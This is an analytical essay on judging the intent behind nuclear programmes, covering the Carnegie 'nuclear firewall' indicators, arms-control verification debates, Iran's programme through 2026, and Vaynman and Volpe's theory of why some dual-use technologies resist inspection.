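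Foster did not list the facts that would reveal a purpose. The US State Department tried to do so in 2005 in its regular report on compliance with arms control agreements. Its warning signs included undeclared plants, purchases through front companies, tighter security than a civilian site needs, and safeguards violations that looked deliberate. Another was a programme that made much more sense for weapons than for civilian purposes, such as producing heavy water when all of a country's civilian reactors used ordinary water.

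### The nuclear firewall

Dalton, Hoffman and colleagues (2017), in *Toward a Nuclear Firewall*, tried to turn signs like these into a method. They spent six years on it at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research organisation in Washington, and consulted dozens of experts and officials from around the world. The six authors included two Chinese nuclear specialists and a former senior official of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. This mix was useful because they wanted the method to give roughly the same answer regardless of who used it or which country it was applied to.

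Analysts using this method first check whether each activity's technical details, quantities and costs fit the purpose the state gives for it. A reactor for training students, for example, should be small, and the state should have students to train and jobs for them afterwards. The analysts then compare the whole programme with a template of what civilian nuclear power programmes normally contain, from fuel plants to safety regulators and accident insurance. Governments already do the first kind of analysis, mostly in private. Dalton and colleagues regard the comparison of whole programmes as their main innovation.

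Analysts can use the template to notice what a programme is missing. Uranium leaves a centrifuge plant as a gas, but most power reactors burn it as solid pellets in metal tubes. A country that says it is enriching uranium for its reactors, but has no plant to turn the gas into fuel, is making something its reactors cannot use. There might be an innocent explanation, such as a delayed fuel plant or a contract with a foreign one, but the country should be able to show the building site or the contract. Similarly, a country that says its rockets are for launching satellites should have ground stations to receive the satellites' signals.

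The absence of activities that a civilian programme needs can be good evidence of a weapons purpose, because a weapons programme has little use for them. A company that makes medical isotopes in a reactor has to certify its product and find hospitals to buy it. A government that wants the reactor for plutonium can skip these steps, but skipping them makes its cover story less convincing.

IAEA inspectors already check whether a declaration is correct and complete. Dalton and colleagues add three more questions and call the result the "five Cs". The warning signs in the table are examples.

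| Term | What analysts ask | Example of a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is what the state declared true? | A container holds less uranium than the records say |
| Completeness | Did the state declare everything it should have? | An undeclared centrifuge workshop |
| Compatibility | Does each activity fit its stated purpose in scale, timing and cost? | Large-scale enrichment long before any reactor needs the fuel |
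| Cohesion | Do separate activities fit together as a weapons programme? | Enrichment, warhead research and long-range missiles advance together |
| Consistency | Does the programme have the usual features of a civilian one? | No independent safety regulator |

Analysts then give each activity a colour. Green activities are peaceful, yellow ones could serve either purpose, and red ones have only a weapons use. Most basic reactor research is green. Enrichment is yellow for everyone, and enrichment above 20 per cent is a particularly significant sign. Analysts also give the whole programme a colour, which can be red even if no single activity is, when the combination strongly suggests a weapon. Dalton and colleagues care at least as much about the direction of change. They would want to talk to a country drifting from green towards yellow long before it reached red.

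A single colour-coded rating for a programme can hide differences that matter to anyone deciding how to respond. According to an excerpt in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence Report on Iran's Nuclear Program*, the State Department judged that during 2021 Iran was expanding enrichment but not doing the key work needed to build a bomb.

Beyond nuclear material, the firewall also covers weapons research, missiles, and preparations by the armed forces, which in several past cases began years before the weapon was ready. It adds 15 yes-or-no questions about context, such as whether the state has an Additional Protocol. The IAEA has an internal guide, the Physical Model, which rates individual signs as strong, medium or weak, but Dalton and colleagues say it has no method for combining them.

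They drafted a scoring system to do that. One score measures latency, as the share of the activities needed for a bomb that a country has already worked on. Another measures how well those activities fit their stated purposes, with more weight on the ones that would help most with a bomb. The simplest version would be a weighted average. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country has an enrichment plant with a weight of 5, a space rocket with a weight of 3 and a research reactor with a weight of 2. An analyst scores their fit from 0 to 1, and gives the plant 0.2 and the others 0.9 each. The overall score is

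(5 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.9) / 10 = 0.55

If another analyst believes the country's explanation for the plant and gives it 0.8, the overall score rises to 0.85. Anyone can check the arithmetic, but most of the difference between the scores comes from a judgement each analyst made before calculating. An average also misses combinations, since two activities that each have a plausible explanation may be alarming together. The project identified some pairs like this but did not publish them.

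### How far to trust the firewall

Dalton and colleagues say they tested the framework on historical and contemporary cases and that it can withstand missing information and deliberate deception. They name no cases and give no results, so outsiders cannot check this. They also used the cases to refine the framework, so it will naturally fit them. They do call the scoring system a proof of concept and ask for rigorous statistical work and independent testing.

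Iraq in 2002 would be a hard test for the firewall. It had hostile neighbours, few allies, a record of hiding weapons and a history of suspicious purchases, all of which count as warning signs under the firewall, but it did not have the weapons programme they suggested. Analysts who relied heavily on context would probably have repeated their governments' mistake. Concentrating on technical activities might have helped them avoid it, but only if they had also worked out that the aluminium tubes were for rockets.

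India before 1974 is an easier case in one way, since the firewall would surely have flagged a country that was separating plutonium long before it had power reactors that could use it. But American and Canadian officials could not have learned from a list of plants whether Indira Gandhi had decided to build a device.

Some of the indicators need a lot of interpretation. Under the firewall, having fewer than ten power reactors is a sign that a country has a weak commercial case for making its own fuel. This would flag the Netherlands, which has one power reactor and a large enrichment plant, and Germany, which closed its last power reactors in 2023 and still enriches uranium. Both countries' plants sell their services abroad, so a sensible analyst would set the warning aside, but a suspicious government could call that an exception for America's friends.

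The indicators are not always independent. Military management, military construction and military guards count as three warning signs, but all three could result from putting the army in charge of nuclear sites.

A government that knows the indicators can try to satisfy them. It might build a small fuel plant purely as camouflage, or set up a safety regulator that never refuses anything. Dalton and colleagues think the range of indicators makes the firewall inherently difficult to game, and that keeping some details secret would make it harder still. They concede that secrecy could weaken the firewall as a deterrent. Secrecy would also make it difficult for an accused state to defend itself, because the state could not check an indicator it had never seen. Still, camouflage costs money and gives inspectors another site to inspect, so a published list might do some good even if states that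 intend to cheat read it.

The authors also accept that the firewall will produce false alarms. They argue that these are tolerable because the firewall is meant to start a conversation early, and they say it should never be the only basis for punishment. This is reasonable if a yellow rating leads only to a few questions. However, they also suggest using the firewall in export controls and at the UN Security Council, where a false alarm could prevent an innocent country from getting a reactor or contribute to sanctions against it.

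### Motive, and programmes that grow under inspection

Carlson argues that analysts can assess even a state's motivation objectively, because it reflects circumstances that outsiders can observe. They can ask whether the state is in a region of tension, is or believes itself to be under threat, is in a confrontation with another state, or has a powerful ally. Japan and South Korea both face a nuclear-armed North Korea, but American protection gives them less reason to want a bomb, and American oversight gives them less opportunity to build one.

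His evidence is that four of the six states found in breach of their safeguards agreements by 2015 (Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria) were, by his count, involved in Middle Eastern politics. That is suggestive, but six is a small number, and inspectors probably look harder where they expect trouble. Jordan and Kuwait are in the same region, and nobody has seriously accused either of seeking a bomb.

Evidence of motive shows why a government might want a weapon, but not that it has decided to get one. Relying on it can also be unfair, because a country's apparent motive grows when its neighbours threaten to attack it, even if it has done nothing itself. So Carlson's questions seem most useful for setting an analyst's initial level of suspicion.

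Carlson is more persuasive about what he calls "safeguarded proliferation". A state could declare every centrifuge, let inspectors into every hall and expand its programme for decades, then expel the inspectors and make material for weapons. Until it expelled them, it might not have broken any safeguards rule, and every favourable conclusion from the IAEA could have been correct. Criteria for judging a programme's purpose are more useful here because the programme is visible from the start, though Carlson admits they are of little use when a programme is secret. Iranian officials, for instance, had talked of building 200 times the enrichment capacity that the 2015 deal allowed. Iran had one large power reactor, and on Holdren's figures that capacity would fuel about seven.

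### Acton's objection

In *The Problem with Nuclear Mind Reading*, Acton (2009) argued that focusing on intent weakens enforcement. The IAEA places importance on a state's intentions, but its investigators do not and cannot assess them. Debates about enforcement therefore turn into unresolvable arguments about ambiguous activities. Decisive action becomes less likely, and in Acton's view the whole system loses credibility.

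Suppose inspectors find that a laboratory enriched some uranium without declaring it. If the IAEA's governing board asks only whether the state should have declared the work, the inspectors have already answered the question. If the board asks why the state did it, the state will offer an innocent reason, its friends will accept it, its rivals will not, and the inspectors will have nothing to add. A government that wanted more time would have a reason to prolong the argument.

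The board has faced cases like this. In 2004 South Korea disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent, and had separated a little plutonium in the 1980s. The board expressed serious concern but did not formally find South Korea in non-compliance. In September 2005 it did find Iran in non-compliance, as the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026) recounts. There were good reasons for the difference, since Iran's undeclared work was much larger and had gone on much longer. But both countries had broken the same kind of rule, and the board's leniency towards South Korea gave Iran grounds to complain of a double standard.

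American assessments have changed with administrations. According to Ford, who worked on arms control compliance at the State Department under George W. Bush, the department's 2010 report cut its discussion of Article II from 639 words to 162. The report dropped the 2005 warning signs and the finding that Iran was violating the article, but kept the statement that a state's purpose mattered. Ford believes the Obama administration removed the criteria to avoid explaining why it no longer applied them to Iran.

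Anyone can check the deletions, but Ford infers the motive from a pattern of behaviour, as he wants the government to do with Iran. The administration may instead have relied on the intelligence agencies' 2007 judgement that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. Ford replies that this judgement covered only work on the weapon itself, and that enrichment continued. Readers with different politics will probably disagree about whether his inference is right.

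He also gives an example that is awkward for Acton. President Bill Clinton said in 1998 that automatic sanctions put officials under pressure "to fudge an evaluation of the facts". After American agencies learned that containers for Chinese M-11 missiles had reached Pakistan, the Clinton administration apparently maintained that nobody could prove there were missiles inside. That question was about physical evidence rather than intent, so governments that do not want to act can find ambiguity in both.

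When both sides want an answer, physical questions are easier to settle than questions about purpose. The International Group on Global Security's *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007) describes a dispute over whether Soviet underground tests had exceeded a limit of 150 kilotons. American officials thought that some had, while European specialists thought the seismic records were consistent with smaller explosions. The Americans had largely overestimated the Soviet tests because they relied on experience from their Nevada test site, where the rock absorbs more of the shock. In 1988 each country set off an explosion with measuring equipment on site to calibrate the estimates, but nobody can run a similar experiment to calibrate a judgement about purpose.

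Acton's argument works best where a state has broken a specific rule, since the board can then act without knowing why the state broke it. It helps much less with safeguarded proliferation, where the state follows every rule until it is ready to leave the treaty. Governments that want to prevent this without guessing at motives need rules about what a peaceful programme may contain.

### Rules that apply whatever the motive

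An American committee proposed rules like this in March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its report is named after Dean Acheson, the State Department official who chaired the committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired its panel of consultants. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did much of the technical thinking.

The Acheson-Lilienthal report observes that work on nuclear power and work on bombs are largely the same. If countries ran their own plants and merely promised not to make weapons, inspectors would have to detect a change of purpose inside a plant that looked the same before and after. The report predicts that this would fail. It also predicts that national plants would themselves cause rivalry, because each country would fear that its neighbour's plants were a head start on a bomb.

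They therefore divided nuclear work into dangerous and safe activities. Mining uranium, producing bomb-usable material and making weapons counted as dangerous, and an international authority would have a monopoly on the mines and plants. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and run small research reactors. They could also run power reactors on fuel that the authority had "denatured", or mixed with other material to make it hard to use in a bomb.

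Under this plan, any enrichment plant in national hands would be a violation, so inspectors would not need to determine its purpose. The authority would also spread its own plants across several countries. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but the seizure would be obvious to everyone, and other countries would have plants too.

The plan's technical assumptions were too optimistic. Denaturing works fairly well for uranium, because a country needs an enrichment plant to undo it, but it offers much less protection with plutonium. The political problems were more serious. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations, adding penalties that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union, which was secretly working on its own bomb, wanted the United States to give up its weapons first, and the talks ended without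 agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty later allowed national plants and relied on inspecting them. Carlson notes that British officials warned the Americans during the negotiations that centrifuges posed a serious risk to the treaty's aims, but the draft of Article IV stayed as it was.

Shared ownership is a milder version of the 1946 idea. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed in 1970 to enrich uranium together, and their company, Urenco, still operates. A partner that wanted to misuse a joint plant would have to deceive or expel the others. But sharing a plant can spread knowledge of how to build one. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs home, where they became the basis of Pakistan's enrichment programme. Russia's international enrichment centre at Angarsk, which opened to foreign partners in 2007, gives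 them a share of the product but no access to the technology.

Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, proposed in 2003 that every plant able to produce bomb-usable material should be under multinational control. Governments did not agree, but in 2019 the IAEA began stocking a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose suppliers cut them off. The reserve makes it a little easier for a country to do without an enrichment plant, but no country is required to do so.

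The main objection to limits of this kind is that they restrict honest states along with dishonest ones. South Korea has a large nuclear industry and asked the United States for consent to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel. Carlson says there is "no serious suggestion" that its intentions are anything but peaceful, but he still thinks the fewer national programmes the better. The two countries' 2015 agreement passed the matter to a joint commission. For South Korea, this was a real burden, imposed because of what a future government might do.

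Other countries have accepted stricter limits. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich or reprocess at all, in return for American nuclear cooperation. It gave up fairly little, because it could buy fuel on the open market. Brazil would have given up much more by making the same commitment, because it already had an enrichment programme and a submarine project. States without enrichment or reprocessing plants also notice that the governments proposing limits usually have them.

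Dalton and colleagues face the same difficulty, because the firewall includes limits as well as indicators. They would ban almost all enrichment above 20 per cent in states without nuclear weapons, and cap research at 1 gram of plutonium and 10 grams of enriched uranium at a single declared site. Inspectors can check these limits by weighing the material and testing it in a laboratory. But existing plants would get a transition period, so the countries that built them first would keep their advantage for a while.

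Capability limits also need interpretation. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear explosions that spread radioactive debris across borders. According to the International Group on Global Security, the English and Russian words for "debris" had slightly different meanings, so the two sides disputed whether escaping gas counted.

Exceptions to a rule can also bring back judgements of purpose. Dalton and colleagues would allow commercial enrichment if a state could show a valid commercial and technical case for it, and someone would have to decide whether the case was genuine. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 raised a similar problem. It restricted where the United States and the Soviet Union could put large early-warning radars but exempted radars for tracking objects in space. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in the middle of Siberia, and said it was for space tracking.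 The two governments argued about it for years before the Soviet Union admitted the breach and took the radar down.

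## What does Iran's programme show about capability and intent?

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit what its nuclear plants could do. The agreement did not depend on settling what the plants were for, which outsiders had been arguing about for thirteen years. They are still arguing about it, and since June 2025 they have known far less about the plants.

### Natanz and the American estimate of 2007

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant near Arak. Keeping Natanz secret was not clearly illegal, although it looked damning. According to the IAEA, the rule at the time normally gave a state until 180 days before nuclear material first arrived at a new plant to submit the plant's design. The clear breaches came to light later, including unreported enrichment experiments in 1999 and 2002.

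In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter rule, which requires a government to provide design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Iran has since stopped applying the rule twice, most recently in February 2021, and the IAEA says it had no right to do so.

In 2005 American intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Two years later they opened a new estimate by judging, also with high confidence, that Iran had "halted its nuclear weapons program" in the autumn of 2003, as the CIA's *The 2007 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran's Nuclear Intentions and Capabilities* recounts. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) noted that the agencies had also changed their judgement of Iran's current intentions, now writing that "we do not know whether it currently intends to develop nuclear weapons."

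The agencies used "nuclear weapons program" to mean weapon design and secret enrichment. The term left out the declared plant at Natanz, which was still growing, but many readers took the estimate's opening sentence to mean that the danger had passed. The agencies also had high confidence that Iran could eventually produce nuclear weapons "if it decides to do so", according to the text that the Acronym Institute reprinted. In a note on the estimate's scope, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2007) warned that intentions are harder to estimate over a decade than capabilities.

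Two months later, Mike McConnell, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that he would change how the estimate described the programme, as Iran Watch's *U.S. National Intelligence Estimate on Iran* records. A spokesman for Ehud Olmert, Israel's prime minister, saw no logical explanation for Iran's investment in its nuclear programme, presumably meaning no civilian explanation.

The estimate's conclusion that Iran had halted a weapons programme was also awkward for Iran, which has always denied having one.

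### The IAEA's findings of December 2015

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) examined suspicions that the agency had set out in 2011, including possible work on detonators and on fitting a new payload to a missile. It concluded that Iran had carried out coordinated activities relevant to developing a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003, and that some activities took place after 2003.

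According to the passage reproduced in USIP's *UN Report on Iran's Past Nuclear Program*, the work did not get beyond "feasibility and scientific studies" and acquiring certain relevant skills and capabilities. The IAEA had no credible indications of such activities after 2009. It also stated that it had found no credible indications that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with them.

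These findings are about activities. The inspectors did not say who had ordered the work or whether anyone had decided to build a bomb. Finding "no credible indications" of work after 2009 is also weaker than finding that Iran stopped in 2009. Wisconsin Project's *Questions Remain in “Final” Report on Iran’s Alleged Weapons Work* argues that on most of the twelve issues the agency repeated its evidence from 2011 because Iran had disclosed little. That criticism seems fair. The agency's board closed the file anyway, partly because the new agreement with Iran depended on it.

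The American agencies and the IAEA both thought that the organised effort ended in 2003. Their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because the IAEA relied partly on intelligence from member states.

### How the 2015 agreement worked

In the agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, Iran repeated its pledge never to seek nuclear weapons, but the other governments did not have to believe it. They wanted to keep Iran's breakout time at about a year so that they would have time to respond, and three limits together achieved this.

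| What Iran limited | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | 3.67 per cent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 203 kg | 15 years |
| Centrifuges enriching uranium | 5,060 of the oldest type | 10 years |

A rough calculation shows why Iran had to accept all three limits. Producing enough enriched uranium for one bomb takes about 5,400 separative work units, starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in the waste. The permitted stock contained only 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of what the IAEA counts as a significant quantity, and would have saved Iran about 950 of those units. The remaining 4,450 would have taken 5,060 centrifuges ten and a half months at one unit each per year, or about a year at their usual, slightly lower output.

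With a little over four times the permitted stock, the same machines would have needed only three and a half months. More centrifuges, better centrifuges or a more highly enriched stock would also have shortened the time.

Inspectors could check all three limits by measuring or counting. An extra tonne of enriched uranium would have been a breach even if Iran wanted it for a power station. Under the agreement, inspectors also followed the supply chain, so that a secret plant would need its own secret suppliers. They monitored uranium from the mines onwards, watched the workshops that made centrifuge parts, and had daily access to Natanz and Fordow. Iran provisionally applied the Additional Protocol, and a dispute over access to a suspicious site was supposed to end within 24 days. The IAEA (2025) estimates that all this cost the agency about €10.4 million a year, far less than military alternatives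 would cost.

Israel's government opposed the agreement, mainly because the limits would expire. President Barack Obama conceded in 2015 that breakout time could shrink almost to zero after about thirteen years, but argued that Iran would reach that point much sooner without an agreement. The negotiators had therefore postponed the question of intent, since the agreement's merit depended partly on what Iran would want in 2030.

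### After the American withdrawal

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the limits. Iran stayed within them for about another year. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its enriched uranium stockpile and enrichment level, and in January 2021 it began enriching to 20 per cent. It went to 60 per cent that April, days after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel.

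Iran also reduced what inspectors could see. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and ended inspectors' access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges. Since then, the IAEA has been unable to say how many centrifuges Iran has. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that Iran could produce enough fissile material for one bomb in about 12 days.

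These steps are limited evidence of intent. Iran announced most of them, took them gradually, and said it would reverse them if sanctions ended. A government seeking a better bargaining position would act this way, but so would one trying to get closer to a bomb without provoking an attack. Even if Iran shipped out its uranium, its engineers would still know how to build and run advanced centrifuges.

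### What 60 per cent enrichment did and did not prove

Neither power reactors nor Iran's research reactor in Tehran needed uranium enriched to 60 per cent. Iran said in 2021 that it wanted 60 per cent material to produce medical isotopes. Such material does have that use, but in far smaller amounts than Iran went on to make. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty to have produced and accumulated uranium at this level.

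The agency estimated the 60 per cent stock at 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025. It had verified 432.9 kg of this and worked out the rest partly from past operating records. At 60 per cent, a significant quantity is about 42 kg of uranium (25 kg of uranium-235 divided by 0.6), so Iran had

440.9 / 42 ≈ 10.5

or roughly ten weapons' worth, if it enriched the material further. Only about 1 per cent of the enrichment work for a bomb then remained, by the same kind of calculation as before. The 5,060 machines that gave the 2015 agreement its year would need about five days per bomb. Iran would no longer have needed a large plant either, so a small hidden one became much more dangerous.

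Iran would still have had to turn the material into metal and build a weapon around it. It could also have had this stock without having decided to build a weapon. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an analyst gives a 40 per cent chance that Iran wants only civilian technology, 50 per cent that it is hedging, and 10 per cent that it has decided to build a bomb. The chance of seeing such a stock is 2 per cent if Iran wants only civilian technology, 50 per cent if it is hedging, and 60 per cent if it has decided to build. After seeing the stock, the analyst should put the civilian explanation at only 2.5 per cent, hedging at 79 per cent and a decision to build at 19 per cent.

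Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent makes it very hard to believe that its programme is purely civilian, but it is weak evidence of whether Iran has decided to build a weapon or is only keeping the option open. A state that had decided to build one might even avoid enriching to 60 per cent where inspectors could measure it.

### The attacks and the loss of continuity of knowledge

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which Iran had failed to explain over several years, and not its stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it had declared. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June.

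Israel began bombing Iran on the morning of the planned visit. The United States struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency.

Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo that September on how inspections could resume. Iran took no steps to carry out the agreement, according to an IAEA report cited in Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. It cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution. UN sanctions had returned by then.

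Iranian officials said the damage had stopped enrichment, but the 60 per cent uranium probably survived. Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections* reported in early 2026 that the IAEA and Western powers believed most of it was intact, much of it in tunnels at Isfahan. Satellite pictures showed regular traffic around a tunnel entrance there. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels in February, and Iran replied that they had been the target of illegal attacks.

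The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February. Two days earlier, American and Iranian negotiators had held indirect talks in Geneva, with the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, present as an adviser. Inspectors did not enter an Iranian nuclear site again until 1 June, when they began a three-day visit to the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

The agency had by then lost continuity of knowledge over the enriched uranium, and a visit to the tunnels might not restore it. If inspectors recovered 400 kg, possibly from under rubble, and Iran said that the rest had leaked away in the bombing, the missing 41 kg would be almost exactly one bomb's worth. Inspectors might never find out whether Iran's account was true.

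### The memorandum of June 2026

On 17 June 2026 Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum in which Iran "reaffirms that it shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons" (NPR, *Read the full text of Trump's preliminary U.S.-Iran agreement*, 2026). The two governments promised to negotiate a final deal within 60 days, a deadline they could extend. They agreed that Iran's enriched uranium would at least be diluted on site under IAEA supervision, by a method still to be settled, and postponed deciding whether Iran could continue enriching.

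Dilution would reduce Iran's capability in a way that inspectors could measure. The promise in paragraph 9 was much harder to check. Iran would maintain "the current status quo of its nuclear program" until there was a final deal, but two weeks earlier the IAEA had reported that it could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had, where it was, or whether enrichment had stopped. Without that information, inspectors could not confirm that the programme was unchanged.

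Iran says the United States broke the memorandum three weeks later by resuming its attacks. American and Iranian officials made indirect contact again in New York on 21 September, but diplomacy remained stalled, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

### The referral and the reports of November 2026

The IAEA's board voted on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. Russia and China can veto any penalty in the Security Council. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the referral "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026).

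Inspectors had visited no Iranian site in the three months before that meeting. They returned to Bushehr later in September. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes a confidential report of 13 November, in which the IAEA said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. The agency suggested that Iran move towards normal inspections in small steps.

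The agency was also "increasingly concerned" about the enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors had been due to visit on the first day of the bombing. It still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

As of 19 November 2026, inspectors had not reached any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that Bushehr was the only place they had inspected in the previous quarter. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said that nothing technical prevented the inspectors from returning.

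### Iran's case

Iran says that its programme has always been peaceful and that it has a right to civilian nuclear technology. Its officials have also cited Ayatollah Ali Khamenei's religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable".

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026), Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, argued that the agency cannot blame Iran for failing to admit inspectors, because it withdrew them itself when it judged Iran too dangerous. Najafi also argued that international law lets a state suspend a treaty obligation that unforeseen events have made impossible to perform, and that in decades of inspections the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of Iran's material.

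Parts of this are persuasive. Israel and the United States bombed plants that were under safeguards, and further attacks followed in 2026. If Iran told the IAEA which tunnel held its surviving uranium, it would risk showing an attacker where to aim, whether it wanted the uranium for a reactor or a bomb. So its silence since June 2025 is weaker evidence of a weapons plan than it would have been in peacetime. Capital FM's *Iran referred to UN Security Council for nuclear non-compliance* reported that Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, accused Western governments of disrupting inspections and then using "that very disruption as a pretext".

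Other parts of Iran's explanation are weaker. Najafi blamed the loss of continuity of knowledge entirely on the war, but inspectors lost track of Iran's centrifuges in 2021, when Iran ended their access to the workshops. Bomb damage also cannot explain why Iran has kept inspectors out of sites that were not bombed. The IAEA counted 13 declared facilities that the June 2025 attacks had not affected, and in the spring of 2026 it got into only the three at Bushehr. Pezeshkian said in September that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is withholding access partly as a bargaining chip.

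Najafi's claim about "one gram" is accurate but proves less than he implied. The IAEA has not found that Iran diverted material, but it has also said it cannot rule out diversion, and that is enough for the board to act.

### What each side claims

The IAEA, American intelligence agencies and Israel address different questions about Iran, though they are often quoted as if they were answering the same one. The table lists their claims separately, along with Iran's own.

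| | Capability | Intent |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium at 60 per cent in June 2025. What remains is unknown. | No finding. It cannot give assurance that the programme is exclusively peaceful. |
| American intelligence | Iran could eventually build a weapon if it decided to (2007). | Unknown in 2007. Not building a weapon as of March 2025. |
| Israel | Iran had enough uranium for nine bombs and could build one within months (June 2025). | Iran was seeking a bomb and had begun turning its uranium into one. |
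| Iran | It has the right to enrich uranium. | It has never wanted a weapon. |

On the first day of the 2025 attacks, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs, which was close to the inspectors' figures. The disagreement was over his claim that Iran had recently taken new steps to turn the uranium into weapons. Within days, Grossi said the IAEA had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon.

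In March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a weapon and that Khamenei had not reauthorised the programme he suspended in 2003. Trump said in June that she was wrong.

Israel has published too little of its evidence for outsiders to judge its claim. The claim could be correct, because a small team can work on weapon design without nuclear material, and inspectors who count uranium would not see that work. The American judgement was also narrower than it sounded. Scientists could have shortened the time to a bomb considerably before Khamenei gave any order, and Iran would still have been "not building" a weapon, in much the same sense that India had not decided to test one in early 1972.

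All these judgements about intent were made before the attacks or in their first days, and the attacks may have changed Iran's intent. Iranian leaders may have concluded that only a bomb would prevent another war, or that trying to build one would provoke it. If they choose to build a bomb, foreign governments will have to find out mainly from spies and satellites.

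## Why are some technologies harder to inspect than others?

Spies and satellites are enough to verify limits on some weapons. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five countries limited their battleships without inspections. A battleship has heavy guns and thick armour that no cargo ship has, and it takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. But to verify limits on uranium enrichment, inspectors have to go inside the plant. Governments have never agreed on routine inspections for biological weapons.

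Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace these differences to two properties of the technology. They point out that almost every technology, including ships, is dual use to some degree, so dual use alone cannot explain why some agreements work and others fail.

### The detection problem and the disclosure problem

The first property, distinguishability, is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on whether the two look different, whether they are developed and deployed differently, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Nuclear technology is hard to distinguish by all four measures. Low distinguishability creates a detection problem because a state can break the agreement through activity that looks civilian, so the other parties need better intelligence or closer inspections to notice.

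Integration, the second property, is how widely armed forces and businesses use a technology, which depends partly on its price. High integration creates a disclosure problem, because an inspector who comes to check one thing will also see others. For example, an inspector visiting a camera drone factory to confirm that it isn't secretly making armed drones might also learn how the firm builds its power systems, which would be useful to a competitor. The inspector might also learn which factories the army would rely on in a war, and an enemy could use that information to choose bombing targets.

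An inspector at an enrichment plant learns very little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no mention of wider military risks in the records. The officials also thought inspections would give Moscow less reason to attack by showing that West Germany was not building a bomb.

The two properties together give four kinds of technology.

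| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | Agreements with few or no inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) | "Dead zone", with almost no agreements (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

A technology is in the dead zone when an agreement on it would need inspections too intrusive for either side to accept. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in this zone too.

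### Testing the theory on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to cover every weapon, and every vehicle for carrying weapons, that states have used since the Industrial Revolution. They worked from existing lists of military technology and checked them against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. This gave them 24 technologies, from torpedoes to cyber weapons. Five of these changed so much that Vaynman and Volpe split each into two cases, making 29 in all.

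The study left out components such as semiconductors and general aids such as electricity. Most of these would have fallen in the dead zone, and since no agreement limits them, including them would have made the theory look better than it deserves. Governments have had little reason to limit electricity anyway.

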